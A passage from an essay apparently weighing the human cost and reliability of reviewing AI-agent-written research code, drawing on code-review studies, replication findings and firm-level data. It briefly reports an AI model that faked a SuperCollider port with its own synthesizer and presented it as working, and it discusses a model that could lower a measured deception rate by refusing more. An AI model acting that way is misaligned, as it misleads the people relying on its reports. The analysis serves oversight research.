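Suppose a reviewer spends an hour reading the code for the deception experiment and two minutes considering each of the 40 choices. They flag eight, which might be two of the three consequential choices and six harmless ones. Each flagged choice takes ten minutes of thought, plus 15 minutes to set up a rerun and read the result. In minutes, the total is:

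60 + (40 × 2) + (8 × (10 + 15)) = 340

If each choice would have taken a person ten minutes on average, making all 40 would have taken 400 minutes, so checking saves an hour. The table shows how the result changes with the number of choices and the length of the reruns, assuming the reviewer always flags one choice in five and reading always takes an hour.

| Number of choices | Making them (minutes) | Checking, no reruns | Checking, 15-minute reruns | Checking, 60-minute reruns |
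|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 130 | 220 |
| 40 | 400 | 220 | 340 | 700 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 460 | 760 | 1,660 |

Checking 40 choices takes longer than making them if a rerun takes more than 22.5 minutes of the reviewer's time. If a rerun takes 30 minutes, each additional choice adds ten minutes to the check, which is as long as making the choice would take. Checking then takes longer than making the choices, no matter how many there are.

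With only ten choices, checking saves no time even without reruns, because the hour of reading takes up all the time saved. A larger experiment spreads that hour over more choices, but it would normally take longer to read. Choices can also interact. For example, a lenient judge might change the conclusion only when combined with a high threshold. Forty choices form 780 pairs, and the formula includes no time for testing any of them.

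The table counts only human time. An AI agent could set up the reruns and reduce the reviewer's part to a few minutes each, which would make checking look much better. But the team would still pay for the computing. Testing eight new judge prompts might cost very little, but testing eight new learning rates with three training runs each would mean training the model 24 times.

### Three costs to compare it with

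The 400 minutes include only the time a person would spend making the choices. Someone who built the whole experiment by hand would also have to type and debug the code, so delegation could save time even if checking the choices took longer than making them.

Checking almost always looks expensive compared with the cost of having an AI make the same choices. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) defines a "Verification Tax" as the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. If the reviewer's time is worth $100 an hour and the agent's work costs $5, the ratio for the deception experiment is about 113, counting only review. The ratio rises whenever AI gets cheaper, even if checking gets no harder.

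This comparison doesn't settle whether to delegate, because a team could improve its ratio by approving everything unread. *Beyond Code Generation* therefore recommends reducing the effort of verification while holding reliability fixed. A reply to Wentworth's essay similarly restates the case for delegation as a claim about results of a given quality.

The savings in the example can disappear if checking the choices has to be as reliable as making them. Suppose the agent got all three consequential choices wrong. A reviewer with a 70% chance of catching each error has about a 34% chance of catching all three. A person who makes each choice correctly 90% of the time would get all three right 73% of the time.

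To match that person, the team could add a second reviewer. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, a wrong choice has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting past both, and together they catch all three about 75% of the time. But two reviews take 680 minutes, compared with the 400 it would have taken to make the choices. The 75% figure may also be optimistic, because two people with similar training could easily overlook the same things.

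If a better agent gets each consequential choice wrong only 30% of the time, each has a 9% chance of still being wrong after a single review. All three then end up right about 75% of the time, for 340 minutes of human work. So whether checking takes less human time than making the choice, at a given reliability, depends on how often the maker is wrong and how good the checker is.

### How people check in practice

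The calculation assumes that the reviewer goes through every choice, but observed reviewers often do less. Some of the experts in *Code Review Comprehension* tried to understand a change fully, while others looked only at selected aspects or parts of it. One reviewed only part of a change because it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head". Another said they rely on the automated tests for really big pull requests.

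Gu and colleagues recorded 52 checks of AI-written analyses. In 41 of them, the analyst began by reading the AI's explanation or code. Analysts often turned to the data after something looked wrong, to test their suspicion. This is efficient, but it means that many of them examined the data closely only if the AI's procedure had already made them suspicious. In 18 checks, the analyst noticed no problem, but only 13 checks involved correct analyses, so at least five missed an error completely, even though the researchers had warned participants that the AI might be wrong.

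In one case, following the AI's reasoning led an analyst to repeat the AI's mistake. The question was how many of the items bought in November were returned. The AI counted every returned unit, but the team in the scenario wanted the number of different products. The analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, saw that the result matched, and accepted it. The assistant in the study is several generations old, but a person can still make this mistake with a newer one.

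The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 also found ways to shorten the check. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed, and some trusted the agent when it used a library or language they didn't know, where they would have had the most to rebuild. These shortcuts save time on reading and noticing, but each could lead a developer to miss a choice. For example, the plan won't include a choice the agent made after writing it.

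Other developers were stricter, especially with code that had to fit into a larger system. One read and approved every line. Developers described having to review everything again after each fix, because an agent that fixes one problem may change other parts of the code too. In the deception experiment, two rounds of fixes would add two hours of reading if each rereading took an hour, as the first reading did, raising the total from 340 minutes to 460.

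Many of the developers also tried to reduce the work in advance by agreeing on a design with the agent, splitting the task into small pieces, and sometimes writing the most important part of the code themselves. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a project after it made an important technical decision in one place and a different one hours later. Planning makes the review easier because the reviewer already knows what to expect. But it works partly by having a person make some of the choices, and it can only cover the ones they foresee. A team could agree on the judge's prompt beforehand and still not think about refusals until the trained model starts refusing.

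Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which made review easier. The interviews recorded how the developers described their work but didn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

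## What human code review finds

Since the 1970s, researchers have counted the errors people find by reading code. They have mostly counted bugs and code that is hard to maintain, so their results are better evidence about whether reviewers find departures from a specification than about whether reviewers notice implementation choices.

### Formal inspections

Michael Fagan of IBM described a strict procedure called inspection in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). A team of about four people, including the program's designer, its programmer and a tester, studied the material separately and then met under a trained moderator. One member, usually the programmer, explained the program in their own words and had to cover every branch at least once. The others asked questions until they recognized an error, which the moderator wrote down. They also had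 checklists of things that might be missing, such as a step to store a value after calculating it.

Fagan reported that inspections found 82% of the errors in a program of 4,439 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Two programmers wrote it, and groups of three to five people inspected first the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the next stage of testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use revealed no more. The project took 46.5 programmer days, including the inspection meetings, while Aetna's estimating software had predicted 62.

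This is a strong result, but it comes from a single program. The 82% is also a share of only the errors eventually found. Six months of use would probably have exposed most serious malfunctions, so Fagan's total may be nearly complete. Research code rarely gets this kind of test, since often nobody runs it again after the paper comes out.

Other figures for reviews and inspections are somewhat lower. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites an estimate from Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that reviews catch 60% of defects. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research by Capers Jones, who put the share of defects caught at 60–65% for formal inspections and around 30% for most forms of testing.

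The imaginary reviewer of the deception experiment had a 70% chance of catching each error, which is within this range. But Fagan's inspectors worked in a group, with checklists and a moderator, so 70% may be too high for one person reading alone. At 60%, the chance of catching all three errors drops from 34% to 22%.

Fagan also limited inspectors to looking for errors. He defined an error as anything that makes a program malfunction or keeps it from producing the expected or specified results. Inspectors weren't supposed to compare alternative designs, because he thought a team worked best with one objective at a time.

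### What reviewers comment on

Most software teams now use a lighter kind of review. Colleagues read a change in a review tool when they have time, comment next to the code, and approve the change without a meeting. Many of their comments have little to do with whether the program works.

Mäntylä and Lassenius studied reviews that were less strict than Fagan's. They observed nine at a company that makes engineering software, where the reviewers still met but made little use of checklists, and analyzed 23 more by students. Reviewers found 388 defects at the company and 371 in the student reviews. About 75% of the defects made the code harder to understand or change, for example because a variable had an uninformative name, without affecting what the program visibly did. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classified more than 1,400 changes made to reviewed code in two projects,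 found a similar ratio of 75 to 25.

Siy and Votta, whose earlier work Mäntylä and Lassenius discuss, also counted false alarms. In 130 inspection sessions, 60% of the findings concerned maintainability, 18% were errors that would make the program fail, and 22% were false alarms. The reviewers' precision was therefore 78% if maintainability problems count as defects, but only 18% if just the errors that cause failures do.

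*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft expected from code review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, watched 17 developers at work, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the most common main reason for doing reviews, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. Yet only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logical slips, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten special case, and only six raised a high-level problem.

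*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gave similar figures for the same company. About 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about long-term maintainability.

Their title claims more than these numbers support, because the numbers measure the share of comments that identify bugs, not the share of bugs that reviewers find. Suppose reviewers leave 20 comments on a pull request and three of them, or 15%, identify real bugs. If the code contained four bugs, the reviewers found 75% of them, but if it contained 30, they found 10%. The share of comments that identify bugs also depends on how much testing came before the review. The programmers whom Mäntylä and Lassenius observed had already tested their code, which would have removed many of the bugs that make a program visibly fail.

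In defense of review, a reply to Czerwonka and colleagues on the blog Entropic Thoughts cites a 2003 book by Barry Boehm and others for the claim that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites research showing that parts of a program tend to need fewer fixes after release if people reviewed more of the changes to them. This is only a correlation, and teams that review carefully may also test carefully. But reviewers clearly do find some serious problems. Five comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample were about security, and a single security flaw can cost a company far more than many hours of review.

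According to the blog post *What are code reviews really good for?*, one group of researchers examined seven open-source projects and judged that the tools they considered could accurately detect 38% of the defects in their classification. That left most of the defects for human reviewers to find.

### Understanding the change

Bacchelli and Bird concluded that reviewers find few deep problems because they have trouble understanding the change, the difficulty that came up most clearly in their interviews. Questions and answers about what a change was for were the second most common kind of comment. Programmers rated finding defects as the goal of review that requires the most understanding, followed by suggesting alternative solutions. Both ranked well ahead of improving the code's style.

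These are also the two things a team most needs when it checks an experiment. A reviewer who only half understands the code can still point out a badly named variable. One senior developer had seen several reviews where someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

Reviewers often needed more than the author's description of a change. One developer complained that people describe one change when they are making many more. A reviewer who relies on such a description can miss the silent decisions. To fill the gaps, reviewers ran the code or wrote to the author, and in 20% to 40% of cases they talked to the author in person. A researcher can question an AI agent in the same way and get an answer much sooner, but still has to know what to ask.

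Reviewers keep some of the understanding they gain, which is useful even if the review finds nothing wrong. All but one of the developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said they reviewed code partly to learn from it or to teach others. In a research team, a person who has reviewed one version of an experiment needs less time to follow the next, and may be able to take over if a colleague leaves.

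Code review also helps a team understand its code, which matters more when AI wrote it, because there may be nobody on the team who understood it to begin with. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which makes software monitoring tools, told LeadDev that the company's backlog of pull requests was growing. Fong-Jones said that if people approve them because an AI has reviewed them, the company could end up running code that neither the submitter nor the reviewer understands.

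### Reviews of AI-written code

Recent studies have more often measured whether people review AI-written code than what the reviewers find. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the accepted agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for code written by people.

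However, many of these reviews weren't independent. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent for the code. That developer didn't write the code, but probably reviewed it with the same assumptions they had when they requested it. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues had to decide whether to count this developer as a reviewer or as the author, so they tried both. They reported that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

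A reviewer who reads the code carefully can still miss what an agent did while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The effects of such actions may never appear in the code. In the deception experiment, for example, the agent might delete some damaged records with a single command and then run a script on the rest. A reviewer could read every line of the script without learning that the deleted records had existed.

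LeadDev describes a case in which the output was also misleading. Sam Aaron, who develops software for making music with code, asked an AI model to make SuperCollider, an existing synthesizer program, run in a web browser. After half an hour the model returned a demonstration that produced sound, but it had failed to get SuperCollider working and had used a simple synthesizer of its own instead. Aaron could discover this because he knew which program should be making the sound. In an experiment, the equivalent would be a plausible number produced by a different method than the one the researcher asked for.

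### Errors in research code

Scientists review each other's code much less than professional programmers do. In *Code Review For and By Scientists* (2014), Petre and Wilson thought this was partly because most researchers didn't publish their code and so had little reason to improve it. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) still described the use of code review as inconsistent.

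Scientists' reluctance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to code review. In 2013 the scientific publisher PLOS and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, arranged for reviews of scientists' code. The biostatistician Roger Peng had worried that such reviews would discourage scientists from sharing their code, but *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013) reports that everybody interviewed volunteered for a second round. They wanted reviews during development, as part of a conversation. After two pilots, Petre and Wilson similarly found that reviewing small changes as scientists made them was more likely to succeed than reviewing a large body of finished code, although scientists first needed somebody to show them how.

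The pilots suggest that scientists would welcome review, but they don't show how many errors it would catch. The best figures on errors in research code come from the Institute for Replication, which organizes teams of researchers to rerun published studies with the original data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 papers from 12 leading journals, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting trivial problems such as missing software packages.

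Some of the errors were large. Authors had duplicated many observations, mislabeled the main treatment variable for many or all observations, or used a different statistical model from the one in the article. Not all errors affected a paper's conclusions. But the institute thinks 25% is probably too low, because the teams may have missed some errors and often could not see how the authors had prepared their data. Only about 30% of the papers came with the raw data and the code for cleaning it.

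These errors had gone undetected through several checks. The authors had worked with the code, and the papers had passed peer review, although reviewers in these fields rarely see the data or code. All 12 journals required authors to share their materials, and most had a data editor who checked that the code produced the published results. That check can't catch a coding error, because the code produces the same wrong number every time it runs. The institute's teams could reproduce the results of 85% of the studies.

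Finding the errors took much more work than an ordinary code review. The teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, although that includes rerunning the analysis and testing alternatives to the authors' choices. In 23 cases, they also rewrote an analysis in different statistical software. Three of these rewrites produced major differences from the published results and ten produced minor ones. Checking an analysis by rewriting it saves very little work, because the checker repeats much of the implementation.

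Experiments with known errors test reviewers more directly, because the experimenters know in advance which errors are there. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, mostly of three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper, look for coding errors, and suggest further tests. At each event, two of the papers contained errors that the organizers had found earlier but hadn't made public. Some were mistakes in preparing the data, such as merging two datasets incorrectly, and others were differences between the code and the article.

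Teams that worked without AI reproduced 94% of the results, and teams that could use ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%. The teams without AI found significantly more of the major coding errors. The ChatGPT models dated from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current AI tools. It still gives a rough idea of how much human time a serious search takes, since three people working for seven hours spend 21 hours on a single paper.

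Most readers never search a paper's code for problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One AI reviewer had identified a problem in a paper's code that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. The scientist assessing this comment wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find it. Another scientist thought an AI reviewer was right that the code lacked a certain check, but couldn't be sure without reading all of it, because the check might have been somewhere else. Confirming that something is missing can therefore take a lot of reading, even after someone has pointed it out.

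### Why a wrong result can look right

Research code is harder to check than a payroll program. The amount each employee should be paid is known, and somebody will complain if it's wrong, but nobody knows in advance what the main result of research code should be. Research code is also often written for a single paper, so its author has little reason to spend days writing tests for the parts that can be tested.

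Duplicated observations, one of the errors found by the Institute for Replication, can make an effect look statistically significant when it isn't. Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of a policy and divides the estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The result is 1.5, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call an effect statistically significant. If the code accidentally includes every observation twice, the estimate stays the same, but the standard error shrinks by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of two, because the software treats the copies as new observations. The ratio rises to about 2.12, which is above the threshold.

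The program runs without an error, and the effect size is unchanged. A reviewer might notice that there are too many observations, but only if they know how many there should be. The line responsible probably merges two tables and looks like any other merge. To find the problem by reading the code, the reviewer would have to know that one of the tables lists some people twice, which is a fact about the data.

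Other errors are visible only to someone who knows the conventions of the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions, each with one planted bug. Claude always found the five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too late. For bugs that broke a convention of the field, such as charging a single tax rate where the law has brackets, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A human reader who didn't know about tax brackets would miss the tax bug, because the arithmetic for a single rate is correct.

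### Questioning choices

Counting people twice is an error, but an economist may have good reasons either to exclude extreme incomes or to keep them, so a reviewer who asks about that choice isn't reporting an error.

Few studies of code review measure how often reviewers question an implementation choice. The closest category in Mäntylä and Lassenius's classification is the "solution approach" defect, where the reviewer thinks of a different way to implement something. They write that finding one takes experience and inventiveness, and that books and guides help little. They knew of no earlier software-engineering research on this kind of finding.

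Even the category of solution approach defects leaves out the choices that matter most here, those that change a study's conclusion. Mäntylä and Lassenius placed it among the defects that don't affect what the program does. A typical suggestion is to replace a complicated data structure with a simple array, which shortens the code without changing its output. If a reviewer suggested excluding refusals from the deception rate, and the conclusion changed, the suggestion wouldn't fit this category. It wouldn't clearly point to a functional defect either, since the original code did what its author intended.

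Bacchelli and Bird also found that about 17% of the programmers said their main reason for reviewing code was to find alternative solutions, meaning ideas that lead to a better implementation. Only four of the 165 managers mentioned this reason at all. Again, these findings don't show how often the programmers would question a choice that works well but affects a study's conclusion.

The Institute for Replication's teams had access to the code, so they could find implementation choices that the articles didn't mention, and they reran analyses with other reasonable options. But they were testing how well published results hold up, and they could use any alternatives they thought of, so their work doesn't establish how many important choices a person would notice by reading the code.

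A direct test would resemble an experiment with planted bugs. Researchers could build the deception experiment so that three of its 40 choices were known to change the conclusion, give the code to reviewers, and count how many of the three each reviewer questioned. They would also have to count the harmless choices that reviewers flagged, since each of those takes time too. None of the studies above did this. The detection rates of 60% to 82% for inspections apply to bugs, and the rate for choices that change the conclusion could be much lower.

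## How time and attention limit review

In the formal inspections that caught 60% to 82% of bugs, several people had hours to study one program. A reviewer working alone usually has less time, and what they find depends on how fast they read, how much they can keep in mind and how tired they are. AI agents produce more code to review without easing any of these limits.

### Reading speed and the size of a change

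Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested whether slower reviews find more defects. They analyzed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own code and record their time and every defect. They found that faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after accounting for differences in developers' ability. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

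At that speed, the imaginary reviewer who spent an hour reading the deception experiment would cover 200 lines. An experiment of 2,000 lines would take ten hours. The developers in the study knew what their code was meant to do, so somebody reading an agent's code might have to go even slower.

A better-known guideline, to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). The book reports the results of a study in which SmartBear, which sells code review software, examined 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. The study counted the defects reviewers found per thousand lines, but not how many the code contained. If large changes contain long stretches of simple code, even a careful reader will find fewer defects per line in them.

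Planting the defects avoids this problem. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) planted defects in one small and two larger changes to an open-source program, then asked 50 people, mostly professional developers, to review them. Reviewers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change.

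### Memory and file order

Baum and colleagues also measured each participant's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Participants with more working memory were moderately better at finding "delocalized" defects, which a reader can recognize only by combining information from different parts of the code. For other defects, working memory made almost no difference.

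Bad implementation choices may often be spread across several parts of the code. In the deception experiment, code in one file might make the judge score refusals as zero, and code in another might divide the number of deceptive answers by the number of all answers. Each line looks sensible on its own, but together they let a model lower its deception rate by refusing more questions. To notice this, the reviewer has to remember the first file while reading the second, which is hard if there are 30 files in between.

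The order of the files matters too. Review tools such as GitHub's usually list them alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analyzed comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments, even after controlling for factors such as the number of lines added to each file.

Later files could get fewer comments because they have fewer problems, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They planted two unrelated defects in two files and had 106 participants review the code, switching the positions of the two files for some of them. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half the reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last.

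An alphabetical list would put `scheming_test.py` after most other files. A reviewer would probably be less alert by the time they reached it, and might already have decided that the experiment was fine.

### Fatigue

Fagan limited inspection meetings to two hours because teams seemed to detect errors less efficiently after that. SmartBear's book recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Both limits come from experience in industry, and neither shows how much a tired reviewer misses.

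Recent evidence on fatigue comes mostly from reviewers' own reports. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Of the 322 respondents who compared reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it was more mentally draining now, while 24% disagreed. About half reported having less patience and focus for reviewing. One interviewee, who had been asked to stay in full control of the code, "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

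The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing, which is probably more than most would like. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter from the developer-analytics vendor DX, cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

### Work that looks finished

A reviewer who can't read everything closely must decide what to skim, and the author's reputation used to help. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said they had reviewed code less rigorously when it came from somebody whose code typically worked. Now the developer can't tell how much of a pull request its author wrote or understood, so they feel they have to examine each one as if it came from an intern.

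A good description of a change used to be another sign of care, since writing one took effort and some understanding. Since AI-assisted coding began, descriptions seem to have improved while authors' understanding has got worse. In the survey, 47% of respondents said they less often see descriptions that lack needed context than before AI-assisted coding, and 20% said more often. But 49% said they more often meet authors who can't explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often.

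Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that a polished description and generated tests can still leave the reviewer of an AI-written pull request unsure whether the code handles unusual cases or fits the project. They cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

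Passing tests are better evidence than a good description, because they rule out some bugs. A reviewer can reasonably spend less time looking for crashes in code that has just run without one. But tests written by the agent can only check what the agent thought of. Suppose it decides to count refusals as honest answers and writes a test that feeds the program three refusals and checks that the deception rate is zero. The test will pass unless the agent made a mistake in carrying out its decision, so a pass provides no evidence about whether the decision was a good one.

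The same thing happens in ordinary software. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how people view their email about 99% of the time. The team noticed only after accepting it. In the survey, 27% of respondents said they come across subtly incorrect code at least half the time. More respondents thought this had become more common (40%) than less common (26%).

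### More code for the same reviewers

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year, the number of significant lines in each change accepted by a person rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these figures suggest that each developer now produces roughly three times as many lines. Agents account for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta responded by letting software approve the changes that it rates as low-risk.

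Houck reports that the median pull request in DX's data grew by 64%. DX sells tools for managing engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but Meta's figures also rose.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), is the broadest study and uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at adopting firms with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't adopted them yet. Code output rose much more than finished software did, which they attribute to review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of code changes.

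*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the November 2026 version of the paper, which covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, but resolved issues, a measure of finished work, rose by only 13.7%. The time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Firms also moved people from writing code to reviewing it, so labor spent on review rose by 43.4% and labor spent on coding fell by 22.7%.

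If these estimates are right, review labor grew about as fast as the code did, so reviewers had roughly as much time for each line as before. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had earlier written that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without much reading, but withdrew the claim because of this study. Woodruff notes, however, that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

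Additional reviewers may be hard to find. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. When an agent has just built an experiment from scratch, there may be nobody who already knows the code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports the same bottleneck in other data. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort in software production at 0.25. An elasticity that far below 1 means more AI work can't easily make up for a shortage of human work, so extra code adds little if the people who review and release it can't keep up.

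Newman and colleagues tested whether developers who used AI for review, or saw more AI-generated comments, had less difficulty keeping up with the number of reviews. None of their four measures was linked to less difficulty, either at the time of the survey or compared with the years before AI-assisted coding. Developers who personally used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

AI review may still be useful. Developers with too many reviews are probably the most likely to try it, which would hide some of its benefit. Of the respondents who were asked about its effects, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

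Most respondents (71%) also said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This could help with research code, because a reviewer who thinks about what an experiment is for is more likely to object to using accuracy as the metric when 95% of the answers are honest. It could also hurt, because a consequential choice can be a single line that excludes some of the data, and a reviewer who leaves the details to an AI might never look at that line.

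### Faster output without more reverts

At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, the extra code mostly led to slower review and more labor. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, describe a company where code received less human review instead. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

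The company reached its goal, with the average active developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, reading one of median length would have taken about 10 minutes before and 18 minutes afterward. With twice as many to read, a reviewer who kept to that speed would have needed about three and a half times as many hours.

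Reviewers didn't put in those hours. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Other studies show signs of less thorough review elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the share of non-AI pull requests with a human review stayed at around 80%, but human comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, on both AI-written and other code. Some of this drop could be harmless, for example if AI tools now fix small problems before a person sees the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects,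 79% of accepted pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

If human review had been preventing many serious bugs, cutting it this much should have done visible damage. He and his colleagues looked at reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers also weren't disproportionately busy fixing bugs in the two weeks after they merged AI-written code.

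These results seriously challenge the view that every change needs a careful human reader. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews hadn't been catching much. Either would fit the earlier finding that most review comments concern how easy the code is to maintain. But He and colleagues read the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they note that their measures miss many defects, production incidents and maintainability problems.

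The measures are even less informative about research, because a bad research choice usually doesn't break anything. If the deception experiment counts refusals as honest answers, the team still gets a publishable number, and nobody has a reason to revert anything.

Suppose a team accepts 100 experiments a year and reverts two of them because they crash. Twelve others had a bad choice when submitted that changes the conclusion. Careful reviewers notice eight of these in time for the agent to fix them, so four get through. Hurried reviewers notice three, so nine get through. The revert rate is 2% in both cases, but the hurried team accepts more than twice as many wrong conclusions.

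Reverts also depend on attention, because somebody has to notice a bad change before undoing it. A team that has stopped reading its code closely may therefore revert fewer bad changes. To estimate how many bad choices get through, a team would have to fully check a random sample of accepted experiments.

### The same hours, spread over more choices

The reviewer of the deception experiment spent two minutes on each of 40 choices, or 80 minutes in total, and had a 70% chance of noticing each bad one. If a larger experiment has 80 choices and the reviewer still has only 80 minutes for this step, each choice gets one minute.

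The effect of spending less time on each choice depends on how the reviewer's chance of noticing a problem changes with time. A simple assumption is that every minute spent on a bad choice gives the reviewer the same chance of seeing the problem, if they haven't seen it already. The chance of missing it after two minutes is 0.3, so the chance of missing it after one minute is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55, and the reviewer notices only about 45% of the bad choices. The table assumes that the number of bad choices grows in proportion to the size of the experiment.

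| Choices in the experiment | Reviewer's time (minutes) | Time per choice | Chance of noticing a bad choice | Bad choices | Noticed, on average | Missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 2 minutes | 70% | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 80 | 1 minute | 45% | 6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 160 | 80 | 30 seconds | 26% | 12 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

The reviewer spends the same amount of time in every row, but the number of missed choices rises almost tenfold. The reviewer may not feel anything has gone wrong, because they notice slightly more problems in the largest experiment than in the smallest. A manager who looked at the hours spent and the number of useful comments would also conclude that review was working as well as before.

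The real decline could be smaller or larger. Kemerer and Paulk's results support the claim that reviewers find less when they read faster, but not this particular curve. The table also leaves out the extra reading a larger experiment requires and the difficulty of remembering 160 choices well enough to see how they interact.

Keeping the chance at 70% would take 160 minutes for 80 choices and 320 minutes for 160 choices. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study seem to have done something like this, and their reviews became a bottleneck, which creates pressure to review faster. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff points out that a team can shorten its approval times by helping people understand changes faster or by having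 them read less, and that both look the same on a dashboard.

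## Which choices change a result, and whether reading the code shows it

A reviewer who is short of time can skip the harmless choices only if they can identify them. Researchers can study which choices matter by giving many analysts the same data and question, recording each analyst's choices, and seeing which ones go with different answers. These many-analyst studies used to be rare because they took months of coordination between research teams, but AI agents have made them easy to run.

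### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses carried out by AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It had up to an hour to write and run an analysis and report whether the data supported the hypothesis.

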